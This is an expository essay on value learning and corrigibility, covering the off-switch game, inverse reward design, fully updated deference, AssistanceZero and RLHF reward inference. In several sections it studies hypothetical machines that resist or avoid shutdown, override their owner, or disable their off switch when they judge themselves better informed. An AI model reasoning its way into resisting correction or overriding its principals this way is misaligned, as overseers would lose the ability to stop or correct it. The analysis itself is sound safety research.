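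Designers of the game still have to supply a prior over θ, a formula for R and some account of how the person acts. The hope is that a machine that keeps learning from the person will be less sensitive to the designers' mistakes.

### The off-switch game

A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off because, as Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether uncertainty about the goal removes this reason. In the game, a robot with a plan can switch itself off, carry out the plan without giving anyone the chance to stop it, or tell a person about the plan and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it proceed or switches it off.

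Suppose a household robot plans to clear out a shed. It estimates an 80% chance that this would please the owner, for a value of 10, and a 20% chance that the shed contains things she wants to keep, for a value of −20. Switching off has a value of 0.

- Going ahead is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4.
- Waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, if she always makes the right decision.

The robot does better by waiting because the owner will stop it exactly when it should stop. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this holds whenever the owner is rational and the robot gives some probability to the plan being good and some to its being bad.

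If the owner gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, waiting is worth 6.8, which is still better than going ahead. The advantage disappears once she is wrong a third of the time. The more confident the robot is, the fewer mistakes it will accept:

| Probability that the plan is good | Value of going ahead | Value of waiting for a perfect owner | Error rate above which the robot won't wait |
|---|---|---|---|
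| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

Designers sometimes want a low tolerance for mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler would press a red button at random, so the car shouldn't have one.

For a robot whose belief about the plan's value is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, they found a formula for the advantage of waiting over its next best option:

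advantage of waiting = σ² × (average slope of approval) − |μ| × P(correction)

The slope measures how much more likely the person is to approve a plan as its value rises. A correction is any decision that overrides the robot's own best guess, and the second term is what the robot would lose if these corrections were random. Waiting is therefore worthwhile when the robot is uncertain and the person's decisions depend on the plan's value.

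This formula depends on the normal distribution, but *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solved the game for any belief and any pattern of human error, and showed that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) studied several kinds of limited rationality and again found that a machine will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about the person's utility.

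Designers can't solve the problem by making a machine as uncertain as possible. Suppose the shed plan has a 99% chance of being good, and answering the robot's question takes time and annoys the owner, which reduces the value she gets by 1. A robot with accurate beliefs goes ahead and produces an average value of 9.7. A robot whose designers set its belief at 80% asks first, and the average falls to 8.9. A robot with no information about her preferences would also have no basis for choosing which plan to suggest. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the more options the robot had, the more value was lost when designers added uncertainty to make it defer.

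### When the person and the machine know different things

The off-switch theorem assumes the person knows what the plan is worth to them. People often have different information from a machine, which can make an off switch more or less useful.

Uncertainty and the ability to ask are more useful when the person knows something the machine doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that even a robot with perfect knowledge of its owner's values might need an off switch, because it could lack an important fact about the world. For example, the owner may know that her neighbour has stored a bicycle in the shed, while the robot does not.

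The robot has less reason to defer when it knows something its owner doesn't. Suppose it has seen that the shed roof is leaking and will ruin everything inside by the evening. The owner doesn't know this and would tell it to stop clearing the shed. Clearing the shed is worth 10 to her and obeying her is worth 0, so a robot that shares her goal does better by ignoring the switch, even though her decision is rational given what she knows. The robot could tell her about the leak, and she would agree if she believed it. But if it can't explain in time, or she can't check, it still has a reason to override her.

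Most people would probably forgive the robot for saving their belongings. But a robot that is wrong about the leak does the same calculation, and its owner can't tell whether it is right or wrong. As machines come to know more than the people they work for, a growing share of their decisions will be like this one, so the theorem will apply less often.

### A written reward as evidence

Many designers will keep writing reward functions by hand. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) suggests that the machine should treat the written function as evidence about what the designer wanted. In the paper's example, Alice expects her robot to travel over grass and dirt. She writes a reward function that sends it quickly to a target and keeps it off the grass, and she tests it on maps of grass and dirt. The robot then encounters lava, which Alice never considered. Her function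 gives lava an arbitrary score, so a robot that takes the function literally may drive into it.

Their method assumes that a designer is more likely to write a reward function if it leads to good behaviour in the environment she had in mind:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the resulting behaviour in the training environment)

This is the Boltzmann formula again, with the design of a reward function as the choice and β as the designer's reliability. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward.

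Suppose Alice's function gives lava a score of 0, and the robot considers two candidates, one in which lava is harmless and one in which crossing it scores −10. Her maps had no lava, so both candidates lead to the same behaviour on them, and she was equally likely to write this function whichever was correct. The robot's odds on the two candidates therefore stay as they were in its prior.

A robot that is uncertain about its reward function still needs a cautious way to act. Suppose the prior gives a 5% probability that lava is dangerous, and a shortcut across it gains 1 if the lava is safe and loses 9 if it isn't. The shortcut is worth 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 on average, so a robot that averages over the candidate reward functions will take it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore used a version of minimax, which makes their robot go around the lava.

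In a small simulated world, a robot using the method reliably avoided lava when its sensors had a separate signal for each kind of ground. When two sensors that had always agreed during training began to disagree, it coped by heading for a target that both detected. In a harder test, the robot received 50 numbers for each square and had no signal for lava. It could still avoid the lava when Alice's reward was a weighted sum of those numbers, but it did worse when her reward used the output of a program that classified each square as grass, dirt or target. The robot then had to explain behaviour based on those classifications with a weighted sum of the original numbers, which made it harder to work out what to be uncertain about.

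This helps anyone who writes a reward function by hand, because they no longer need to anticipate everything. They can describe what they want in familiar situations and record which ones those were, and the machine won't assume lava is acceptable just because they didn't mention it. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) makes the job easier still by letting the designer write a separate reward function for each environment, without worrying about whether one function suits them all. The robot then combines these functions as independent evidence about the true one. Independence is a strong assumption, though, because a designer who forgets about lava in one environment will probably forget about it in all of them.

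The method still needs a hand-written prior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that it can't be expected to work unless that prior includes a reasonable approximation to the true reward. If the robot saw only the colour of each square, for example, probably no weighted sum of red, green and blue would describe what Alice wants. Minimax also requires choosing which outcome counts as zero, because that choice changes the answer. Of the several reference points they tried, the average experience in training worked best, probably because their test maps resembled the training maps. Their robot also avoids anything unfamiliar, even a giant pot of gold. They expected that designers would eventually need to answer follow-up questions from the robot. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) developed the method further but still needs a prior over true rewards.

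### Mistakes that the machine can't doubt

A machine defers because it is uncertain about θ, but it treats the rest of its program as correct. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how this affects the off switch, using a game in which θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The machine can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The person knows θ and tells the machine what to do. In 10% of cases, a sign error by the programmers makes the machine calculate the value of the risky action as 2 + 52θ.

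The faulty machine values the risky action at either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes that action whatever the person says. It is uncertain about θ and has the right prior, but its uncertainty doesn't affect its decision. In 5% of all cases, θ is 1 and the machine is faulty, and these cases alone lower the average by 2.5. Even if the person gives perfect instructions in every case, the average result is about −1.

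Adding a shutdown command doesn't help if the machine decides whether to obey. Carey then considers a machine hard-coded to shut down on command. The person first orders the safe action, then orders a shutdown if the machine disobeys. A working machine earns 1 and a faulty one shuts down before doing any harm, so the average is 0.9.

This protection fails if the machine can avoid the situation in which it has to obey. The faulty machine has a reason to avoid it because it calculates that a shutdown would be a harmful human mistake. Programmers could give it a large reward for shutting down, but then working machines would shut themselves down too. They could instead make the shutdown reward equal to what the machine expects from continuing. This works if avoiding the shutdown button slightly lowers the machine's total reward, but not if avoiding it slightly raises that reward, for example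 because the machine can use the button's parts for something else.

Carey says that a wrong prior could easily cause the same problem. In the shed example, if the designers had left out the possibility that the owner has things in the shed she wants to keep, the robot would be 100% sure that the plan was good. It would then wait only for an owner who never made mistakes.

One proposed safeguard makes the machine follow orders for a trial period and checks how well it predicts them. If it predicts them badly, it defers to people permanently. Carey gives the counterexample of a machine that can't distinguish two actions, one good and one bad. It sees the person choose what it considers the same action every time, so it predicts the orders perfectly and passes the test, and then it carries out the bad action.

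Carey chose the size and frequency of these errors to make the point, so the examples don't show how often real systems would fail. But the mechanism is simple, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had listed wrong models as a subject for future work. Carey recommends a small, separate shutdown module that programmers can verify and that keeps working when the prior and the reward formula are wrong. Carey thinks such a system could probably be described within the same framework. The recommendation seems right, because the off switch matters most when the rest of the program has failed.

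### Fully updated deference

Even without a programming error, deference should fade as the machine learns, which is known as the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as the reply of Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, MIRI, to the research programme at Russell's centre, CHAI.

The article *updated deference* gives the full argument. It describes a machine that considers three possible sets of human values equally likely, where no outcome is nearly ideal for all three. Suppose the machine could achieve 100 by pursuing the right set and 0 by pursuing either of the others. A compromise would be worth 40 whichever set is right. People are less capable than the machine but know which set is correct, so they would achieve 60 by switching it off and pursuing their values themselves.

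If the machine could only guess, compromise or be switched off, it should let people switch it off, since guessing is worth 33 on average and compromising 40. But it could also stay on, watch people until it learned which set was right, and then score nearly 100. A machine that can foresee this has a reason to resist being switched off while it is still uncertain.

The obvious repairs conflict with each other. If designers limit what the machine can learn by making human behaviour uninformative about values, the machine also loses its reason to think that people would do well without it. If they give it uncertainty that no evidence can resolve, it will eventually average over what remains, as Dewey's value learner does, and act as though it had a fixed goal.

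The article accepts that if the prior includes the person's true values and the behaviour model is good enough, the machine does no harm when it stops deferring, because the person really does get nearly 100. It also finds it plausible that a rule for learning human values from evidence would be much shorter than a direct description of those values, which is an important point in favour of IRL. But it adds that no formal proposal for such a rule had survived criticism as of 2017.

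The argument is therefore about what happens when the prior is wrong. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a machine that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It is uncertain only about the colour, so asking people will never make it reconsider making paperclips.

The habitual coffee drinker who prefers tea on reflection is a less dramatic case. After 100 choices, the machine put the odds that this person preferred coffee at more than 200 quadrillion to 1. If coffee is worth 1 when it is right and −1 when it is wrong, the machine will wait for an answer only if it expects the person to answer wrongly less than once in 200 quadrillion times. The designers had assumed an error rate of 27%, so the machine makes the coffee without waiting. If the person refuses the cup, the machine treats the refusal as one more noisy choice. It would take 40 refusals in a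 row to bring the odds back to even.

One reply is that a machine might never learn everything about a person's values, since new situations keep raising new questions. It might also need people's knowledge of facts. Both arguments are reasonable for a household robot, whose owner can keep correcting it for years. They are weaker for a machine that understands people and the world better than its owner does, because it would have less to learn from her. "The Off-Switch Game" notes a related weakness. In the game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide for itself.

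A more basic objection is that the person may have no single utility function for the machine to learn. *The Specification Trap* (2025) applies the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that some values can't be compared on one scale. If he was right, a machine that is uncertain about which utility function a person has is wrong to assume that there is a single one. Benavoli and colleagues have extended the off-switch game to people who can't compare some of their options, so the framework can at least represent this possibility.

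### Building houses in Minecraft

Until recently, researchers had solved only small assistance games, usually with ten or fewer possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) created one with over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. It takes place in a version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build things out of blocks. A person builds a house from a blueprint, and an assistant that can't see the blueprint tries to help. The world is an 11 by 10 by 10 grid, and each location holds either air or one of nine kinds of block. The person and the assistant can each move, place a block, break a block or do nothing.

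The blueprint is θ, and both players score 1 for each correct change to the house and lose 1 for each incorrect one. The assistant has to infer the design from the blocks the person places and breaks, because it cannot ask questions in words.

Laidlaw and colleagues first used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train an assistant with a simulated person. The assistant learned to do almost nothing. Its early guesses were mostly wrong and lost points, and its score also depended on what the person did, so it received little useful feedback. It helped slightly more when they rewarded it only for its own blocks, but that setup is no longer an assistance game. They warn that such an assistant could gain by preventing the person from acting and taking those actions itself.

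Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, which learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level. At each step:

1. A neural network looks at everything that has happened so far. It predicts which block belongs in each location and what the person will do next, and it also suggests actions and estimates how well the game will go.
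2. A search procedure tries out sequences of actions. It uses the network's predictions to simulate the person's responses, and scores each action by its average reward over the possible blueprints.
3. The assistant takes an action that did well in the search.

During training, the network adjusts its suggestions to match the results of the search, and corrects its predictions using the real blueprints, scores and human actions. These are the results for 1,000 games on houses that the assistants had not seen in training:

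| Assistant | House completed | Actions by the simulated person | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The trained network did just as well without the search, so its advantage over PPO didn't come from extra computation during the game.

The simulated person in these tests was a network trained to imitate people. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight such models with recordings of five people building 18 houses. Two of the models assumed that people pursue their goal almost optimally, and one of those approximated Boltzmann rationality. Both predicted people's actions badly and built houses much faster than people do, and the assistants trained with them performed worst. The models that imitated people predicted their actions best, but most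 built too slowly because small errors accumulated. The best assistants were trained with models that combined imitation with planning. The usual hand-written behaviour model would therefore have produced a worse assistant. But replacing it required recordings of people whose goals the researchers already knew, as Shah and colleagues' known-rewards algorithm did.

Laidlaw and colleagues then tested the assistant with 16 people. Each person built one house for practice, then the same house four more times, in varying order to account for practice effects: alone, with AssistanceZero, with a human expert, and with an assistant trained to imitate a human assistant. People needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They were impressed by how well AssistanceZero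 learned from corrections. In one case, it built walls too high, and when the person broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant broke the rest.

This is good evidence that a machine can act usefully while uncertain about an enormous number of goals. The comparison with the imitating assistant is less informative, because that assistant had recordings of an expert helping with only nine houses. The study didn't test an off switch, or what happens when the assistant's assumptions are wrong.

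Laidlaw and colleagues derived the prior from a collection of houses made by people who had been free to build any house they liked. They shrank some of the houses to fit the grid. The assistant trained on some houses from this collection and the participants built others, so the prior suited the test by design. The assistant would have expected a house even if a participant had wanted to build a bridge.

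The reward formula was still written by hand. It counts every block equally, so a missing flowerpot matters as much as a missing piece of roof. That is acceptable when a blueprint defines success exactly, but few things people want come with one. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in a similar game, with many written tasks in place of the houses. Somebody would have to choose those tasks, and another language model would judge whether the assistant had completed them.

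## Do language models supply the prior that designers could not write?

A language model starts with much more than the Minecraft assistant, which had only a prior over houses. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers train a neural network to predict the next piece of text in material that includes recipes, contracts, apologies, advice columns and arguments about right and wrong. Soares imagined a machine that asked about wind patterns long before it asked whether happy people need brains. A model trained on a large part of what people have written is unlikely to make that mistake.

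But a good predictor of text won't necessarily do what its user wants, so developers train it further. The best-known method is a form of reward inference.

### Comparisons as behaviour

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has three steps:

1. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one.
2. Developers train a reward model, usually a second language model that outputs a number, so that its scores account for the picks.
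3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the original model until its answers score well, with a penalty for straying too far from how it wrote before.

In the second step, the picks are the behaviour and the scores are the reward function. The behaviour model is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

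Here r(A) is the score of answer A. This is the Boltzmann formula for a choice between two options, with β set to 1. Designers choose the formula by hand, no matter how many comparisons they collect.

Suppose seven in ten raters prefer answer A to answer B. Each pick of A widens the gap between the answers' scores in proportion to the probability the formula had given B, and each pick of B narrows it in proportion to the probability given A. Once the formula gives A a 70% chance, seven increases of 0.3 balance three decreases of 0.7, so the gap settles at ln(7/3), or about 0.85.

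The formula uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. If every answer to a prompt scored 10 points more, the predictions wouldn't change, so the comparisons can't show whether a good poem is worth more than a good tax return. This doesn't matter for a chatbot that answers whatever people ask, but it would for a machine that chose its own tasks.

Developers like comparisons because judging answers is easier than writing them. In *Lecture 8* of his RLHF course, Lambert points out that people who couldn't write a good answer can still reliably tell which of two is better. He also finds it odd that IRL is nearly absent from RLHF practice, given how close the two ideas are. By IRL he means learning a reward from what people do, whereas in RLHF people judge what a model has done.

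### What the formula assumes about raters

Giving each answer a single score is a strong assumption. It is usually justified by a theorem that von Neumann and Morgenstern published in 1947, which shows that a single utility function can represent a person's preferences if they satisfy four axioms. The person must be able to compare any two options, and their preferences must not form a circle. No option can be so good or so bad that no odds would offset it. And if the person prefers one gamble to another, mixing both with the same third gamble must not reverse that preference.

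Lambert argues that essentially none of this holds for RLHF. Preferences drift during and after labelling, depend on framing, can be circular when the answers are complicated, and have many dimensions that the score reduces to one. The last point is weaker than the others, because someone who cares about both accuracy and warmth may still trade them off consistently, and then one number is enough. Drift and framing are more serious, because developers collect a label once and train on it repeatedly.

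Pooling raters causes problems even when each of them is consistent. Suppose one rater ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. To match these splits, the formula would have to score A above B, B above C, and C above A, each by ln 2, which is impossible. Its best fit scores all three answers equally and so predicts an even split in every comparison, when the real split is two to one. Lambert connects this kind of difficulty to Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which proves that no voting rule can combine individual rankings while meeting a few basic standards of fairness.

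The formula also can't distinguish strong disagreement among raters from a slight preference they all share. Suppose 60% of raters like short answers and pick the short one 95% of the time, while the other 40% like long answers just as strongly. The short answer wins 59% of the comparisons, as it would if every rater had the same slight preference for it. The reward model learns a reward gap of 0.36 in both cases, and the trained assistant writes short answers for everyone.

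A rater's pick may be poor evidence of what the rater values. Lambert cites Amartya Sen's objection that choice and preference differ, and Albert Hirschman's observation that people have preferences about their own preferences, like a smoker who wishes they could quit. A rater may enjoy flattery and wish they didn't, but the label records only the enjoyment. Lambert warns that such biases pass from the data into the model, and he cites research on sycophancy and bias toward longer answers.

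Designers influence the data in less obvious ways too. For its early Claude models, Anthropic used an eight-point scale with no option for a tie, which forced raters to favor one response, while the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena allowed ties. Most developers reduce each rating to a winner and a loser before they fit the formula, so a narrow win and a decisive one get the same label.

Paid raters also work from detailed instructions. OpenAI gave the raters for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, pages of guidance on ranking answers for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. Lambert asks whether raters follow such instructions or their own values. If they follow the instructions, their rankings mostly show how they interpret OpenAI's values, and the reward model learns their interpretation of a hand-written specification.

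### A reward from demonstrations

Developers also collect demonstrations, which are examples of good answers. They usually train the model to reproduce these word by word, a step known as supervised fine-tuning. This gives them no reward function to inspect or reuse. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, extract one from the same examples. Their method, PARED, works as follows:

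1. A practitioner chooses a few features of an answer. The experiments used eight: a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score, both supplied by another language model, the length of the answer, and five numbers describing its topics.
2. A discriminator sees only these features and estimates the probability D that an answer is a demonstration and not the model's own work.
3. The reward for an answer is ln D, so answers that resemble the demonstrations earn more.
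4. Reinforcement learning trains the model on this reward, and the discriminator is trained again and again on the model's latest answers.

This is an adversarial method like the one Ho and Ermon introduced, with a reward function small enough for a person to read. The discriminator has 44 weights, one for each feature, each feature squared and each product of two features, compared with 360 million parameters in the reward model for Google Maps.

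Wiliński and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 4,000 demonstrations, half written for adults and half for children. Another language model then compared its answers with those of the original Qwen on 800 new prompts. The same test on Gemma 3-4B, a small model from Google, came out differently. The figures are win rates over each model's original version, with ties left out:

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Gemma 3-4B |
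|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning alone | 79.0% | 50.1% |
| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 85.8% | 61.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then the average of the two scores as the reward | 73.8% | 75.9% |

PARED improved on fine-tuning for both models, so the demonstrations contained something useful that fine-tuning had missed. The bottom row tests whether learning the weights helps. Its reward is the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, with equal weights that the researchers set by hand. The learned reward did much better than this average for Qwen, but 14 points worse for Gemma. Two models are too few to show which result is more typical.

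The choice of features mattered at least as much as the learning. In one run, Wiliński and colleagues trained the discriminator once and then froze it. It had learned a positive weight on length, so the model learned to write longer answers, and their average length grew from 574 tokens (word fragments) to 1,480. For an adult's question, that increase multiplies the odds that an answer counts as a demonstration by about ten, if we ignore the weights that combine length with other features. By the end, the discriminator rated a real demonstration above one of the model's answers only about 8% of the time, and the model's win rate was 58.1%, well below that of fine-tuning alone.

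Retraining the discriminator during training prevented this and gave the 85.8% in the table. But the frozen discriminator did nearly as well, at 83.7%, when length was removed from the list of eight features. For a Qwen model that had skipped fine-tuning, removing length raised PARED's win rate from 72.1% to 84.6%. That 12.5-point gain is larger than PARED's 6.8-point gain over fine-tuning, so a designer's removal of one feature changed the outcome more than inverse reinforcement learning did.

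Despite the paper's title, the demonstrations came from GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, and not from humans, so PARED inferred what distinguishes GPT-5.1's answers from Qwen's. Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge both this and their reliance on a single language model as judge, which may favour a certain style or length. The results are good evidence that IRL can extract a usable reward from demonstrations, but they provide little evidence about human values.

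### Working backwards from a trained model

IRL can also help people check what a model has learned. In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) apply IRL to a trained language model instead of a person and try to recover the reward behind its behaviour. They first trained several small models to be less toxic, using a program that detects toxic text as the known reward. For each family of models, they then collected 20,000 pairs of answers, each with one answer from before this training and one from after. They used IRL to infer a reward from these pairs, treating the later answer as the preferred one.

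Many reward functions fit pairs like these. Patel and colleagues give extra weight to the pairs that the inferred reward gets wrong or scores almost equally, which they call failures. They prove that stricter requirements on these pairs leave fewer reward functions to choose from. When they used a reward inferred this way to train a fresh model, about 6% of its answers were toxic, compared with 9% for a reward from standard IRL and 4% for the true reward.

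Their other results are less consistent. For maximum-entropy IRL on one of the models, they measured how well the inferred reward sorted pairs (F1, where higher is better) and how far it was from the true reward after removing differences of scale (STARC, where lower is better):

| Method | F1 | STARC |
|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL | 0.760 | 0.709 |
| Extra weight on failures identified from true toxicity labels | 0.757 | 0.628 |
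| Extra weight on failures identified from the inferred reward itself | 0.802 | 0.822 |

The paper's text reports that the version in the bottom row has the lowest STARC error, but in these figures it has the highest. That version was the best classifier, but its reward function was the furthest from the true one. This is a small example of what Lambert calls objective mismatch, where training improves one measure while people care about another.

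The theorem doesn't prevent this. A smaller set of reward functions is an improvement only if it still contains the true one, and if two answers are about equally toxic, requiring a wide gap between them can rule out the true function. Patel and colleagues note that their method may treat a real near-tie as an error. The version with true labels avoids some of this, but anyone who already has those labels has less need for IRL.

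### A reward that outlives the model

When developers build safety into a model's parameters, they have to redo much of the work for the next model. Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this alignment waste. They propose learning a reward from expert data alone, without training any policy alongside it, and maintaining it like software. Automated attackers would search for situations that the reward scores wrongly, and people would decide which flaws to fix. Each repair would have to withstand further attacks and pass a set of known good cases before it was accepted.

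*Mixture of Autoencoder Experts Guidance using Unlabeled and Incomplete Data for Exploration* (2025) describes a reward of this general kind. It relies on autoencoders, networks trained to compress an input and then rebuild it. An autoencoder trained only on an expert's situations rebuilds those well and most others badly, so the quality of the reconstruction indicates how closely a situation resembles the expert's. The system combines several autoencoders, each specialising in a different part of the expert's behaviour, and uses their combined output to guide a learner's exploration.

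Such a reward measures how closely the machine's behaviour resembles past behaviour. In a situation that no expert has faced, it tends to be low whether the machine acts well or badly. The cautious robot in "Inverse Reward Design" similarly avoided a pot of gold because it was unfamiliar.

Malomgré and Simoens offer a plan for the upkeep that a hand-written prior needs, but they have tested it only in a toy three-dimensional world, not with a language model. In that test, a reward learned from a few expert samples spread to a region where it didn't belong, and a repair corrected it. PARED gives some indirect evidence for and against this plan. Its frozen reward failed badly once a model optimised against it, which suggests that learning a reward separately and reusing it is risky. But the weight on length was visible, and removing that one feature fixed most of the problem, which is the kind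 of repair Malomgré and Simoens propose.

### What pretraining adds

Two of PARED's eight features, helpfulness and harmlessness, would have been impossible to write as code because nobody has a formula for them. Wiliński and colleagues chose the features by hand, but they could use these two only because another language model had learned what people mean by the words, mostly from pretraining on text.

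Pretraining probably supplies a similar prior for the reward models in RLHF. A few thousand comparisons are compatible with a vast number of reward functions, and most of these depend on accidental features of the data, such as how often the preferred answers contain a comma. A reward model built on a language model already represents differences in accuracy, rudeness and relevance, so it can learn from comparisons that would teach an untrained network very little. In Bayesian terms, pretraining has changed the prior P(R) before the first comparison. In 2018, Xu, Ratner and colleagues deliberately learned a prior from demonstrations of related tasks, whereas language models acquire one as a by-product of predicting text.

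People also write about their mistakes. Diaries, novels and advice columns are full of missed deadlines, temptation and regret, so a model trained on them learns a good deal about how people fail to do what they want. Evans and colleagues had to write this knowledge into their donut-shop learner one bias at a time.

But a model that predicts all kinds of text has to predict what con men write as well as what doctors write. As in Christiano's objection to Cannell, something besides accurate prediction has to determine which of these predictions a machine should act on. Developers of current assistants do this after pretraining, using demonstrations, comparisons and written instructions.

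### Did specification turn out to be easy?

Before language models, much of the alignment literature assumed that somebody would have to specify values in a form a machine could maximise. Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrated the danger with a story about a genie. Someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be further from its centre, and the genie grants the wish by throwing her out of the building. The wish did not include her surviving unhurt, or anything else the person cared about.

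Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable public model, was evidence against part of this worry, because it generally did what users meant and gave sensible answers to ethical questions. He had in mind an explicit function that people can ask about any outcome and that answers about as well as an ordinary person. He thought GPT-4 was close to this for outcomes described in text, and that its successors would get there soon. He considered such a function more useful than understanding alone, since a machine might understand human values perfectly and still lie about them or say nothing.

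If Barnett was right, the rest of a value learner's reward function could be a very short program that describes an outcome to the model and asks whether it is good. He concluded that the complexity of human values shows only that machines must learn them, because people can't write them out in code. He thought this complexity was little evidence of how hard alignment is.

Barnett thought that Yudkowsky, Soares and Rob Bensinger, all of MIRI, should now consider alignment easier than they had before. He relied largely on their own writing as evidence that they had expected specification to be hard. Soares wrote in 2016 that it would not be easy to extract preferences safely from a model of a human. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room, and called this a fairly realistic picture of AI. Barnett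 guessed that they had expected machines to understand language only shortly before becoming dangerous, too late for this ability to help. Bensinger has said that he and Yudkowsky didn't predict that the language skills of GPT-3 and GPT-4 would arrive so early.

Yudkowsky rejected this reading of his work, saying he had always expected a superintelligent machine to predict human judgements easily. His point about the genie was that values contain a lot of detail, all of which would have to get into what the machine wants. That is much harder than getting it into what the machine knows. Soares had likewise said that most of the problem is getting a powerful mind to pursue any chosen goal at all.

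Barnett had agreed from the start that GPT-4's answers don't show that it cares about anything, so the two sides were partly arguing about different claims. A year later, he wrote that he stood by the essay's content but had worded it carelessly. He restated his main point as a claim about behaviour. Around 2015, he said, people on LessWrong commonly imagined a machine that would follow a flawed goal to its literal extreme, whereas language models usually act on what users intend.

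Barnett has the better case on the history of specification. In describing the problem, MIRI itself called for a function that takes a description of the world and returns its value. A later reviewer of Barnett's essay agreed that opinion had shifted, writing that in 2007 people like the reviewer had thought it impossible to safely extract even approximate human values into a convenient form. But Yudkowsky and Soares are right that having such a function doesn't make a machine act on it.

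### Why a better model of the world may not be enough

One commenter on the dispute objected that a short program could also telephone a stranger and ask what is good, and nobody thinks that program solves alignment. Others replied that the stranger would be slow and know nothing about the situation, whereas a language model could be part of the machine and share its knowledge. This reply addresses the practical difficulties of consulting somebody, but it leaves open why the machine would act on the answer.

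Another commenter's point about priors is harder to answer. As a model learns more about the world, any goal becomes easier to specify in terms of what the model already knows, including goals nobody wants. Suppose that without a model of people, it takes 10,000,020 bits to describe "what people value" and 10,000,000 bits to describe "what people will approve of". With a good model of people, the descriptions shrink to 120 bits and 100 bits. Both are now short enough to learn, but the difference is still 20 bits, so a prior that halves a goal's probability for each extra bit still favours approval by 2²⁰, or about a million to one.

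These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real difference or even its sign. Training also doesn't follow such a prior exactly. But the argument shows why good moral judgement in a language model is weaker evidence than it appears. Pretraining makes the right goal learnable, but later training still has to select it over similar goals that earn the same reward.

Soares also objected that answering everyday dilemmas as well as a person does isn't enough for specification, because the hard part is finding concepts that stay good when something optimises for them strongly. Barnett replied that if anyone can identify such concepts, ordinary people must be able to, at least indirectly, and that GPT-4 could nearly match them. Soares granted that sufficiently careful people could do it indirectly, but added that small flaws in how a model represents human reflection could grow into large differences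 in the conclusions that reflection reaches.

Barnett and Yudkowsky may also have meant different things by human values. Barnett's standard was the judgement of an ordinary person today. Yudkowsky has proposed a more demanding one, roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Barnett treats that as an ideal to hope for, not a requirement for survival. He quotes Yudkowsky as saying that his warnings are about a far more basic goal, building a machine that doesn't kill everyone.

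### Learned judgements under pressure

PARED's bottom row is a small test of Soares's objection, because it reports the results of optimising directly for a language model's scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. This improved Gemma but apparently made the fine-tuned Qwen worse, on both adults' and children's prompts, although some of Qwen's decline could be due to chance. The reinforcement learning was also mild compared with what a superhuman planner could do.

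Patel and colleagues provide some evidence about unfamiliar cases. Their failure-aware reward learned to classify toxicity from text generated by a language model. It was correct on 91% of examples of that kind of text and 82% of comments that people had written online. Standard IRL dropped from 83% to 77%. The failure-aware reward's accuracy fell by 9 points even though toxicity is about as simple as a value can be.

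Both studies used models far smaller than the ones Barnett had in mind, and larger models may well do better. Still, the results suggest that a test of his claim should include the strange outcomes a strong optimiser would look for, because a machine that used a language model as its value function would be doing that search. Sensible answers to a list of moral questions only show how a model scores familiar outcomes.

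*How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* suggests that safety depends mostly on a machine's motivation to reject options for rogue behaviour, such as escaping human control. On this view, the machine doesn't have to want the same long-term outcomes as people, and the concepts behind its refusals don't have to be human-like, as long as it behaves safely in the dangerous situations it actually meets.

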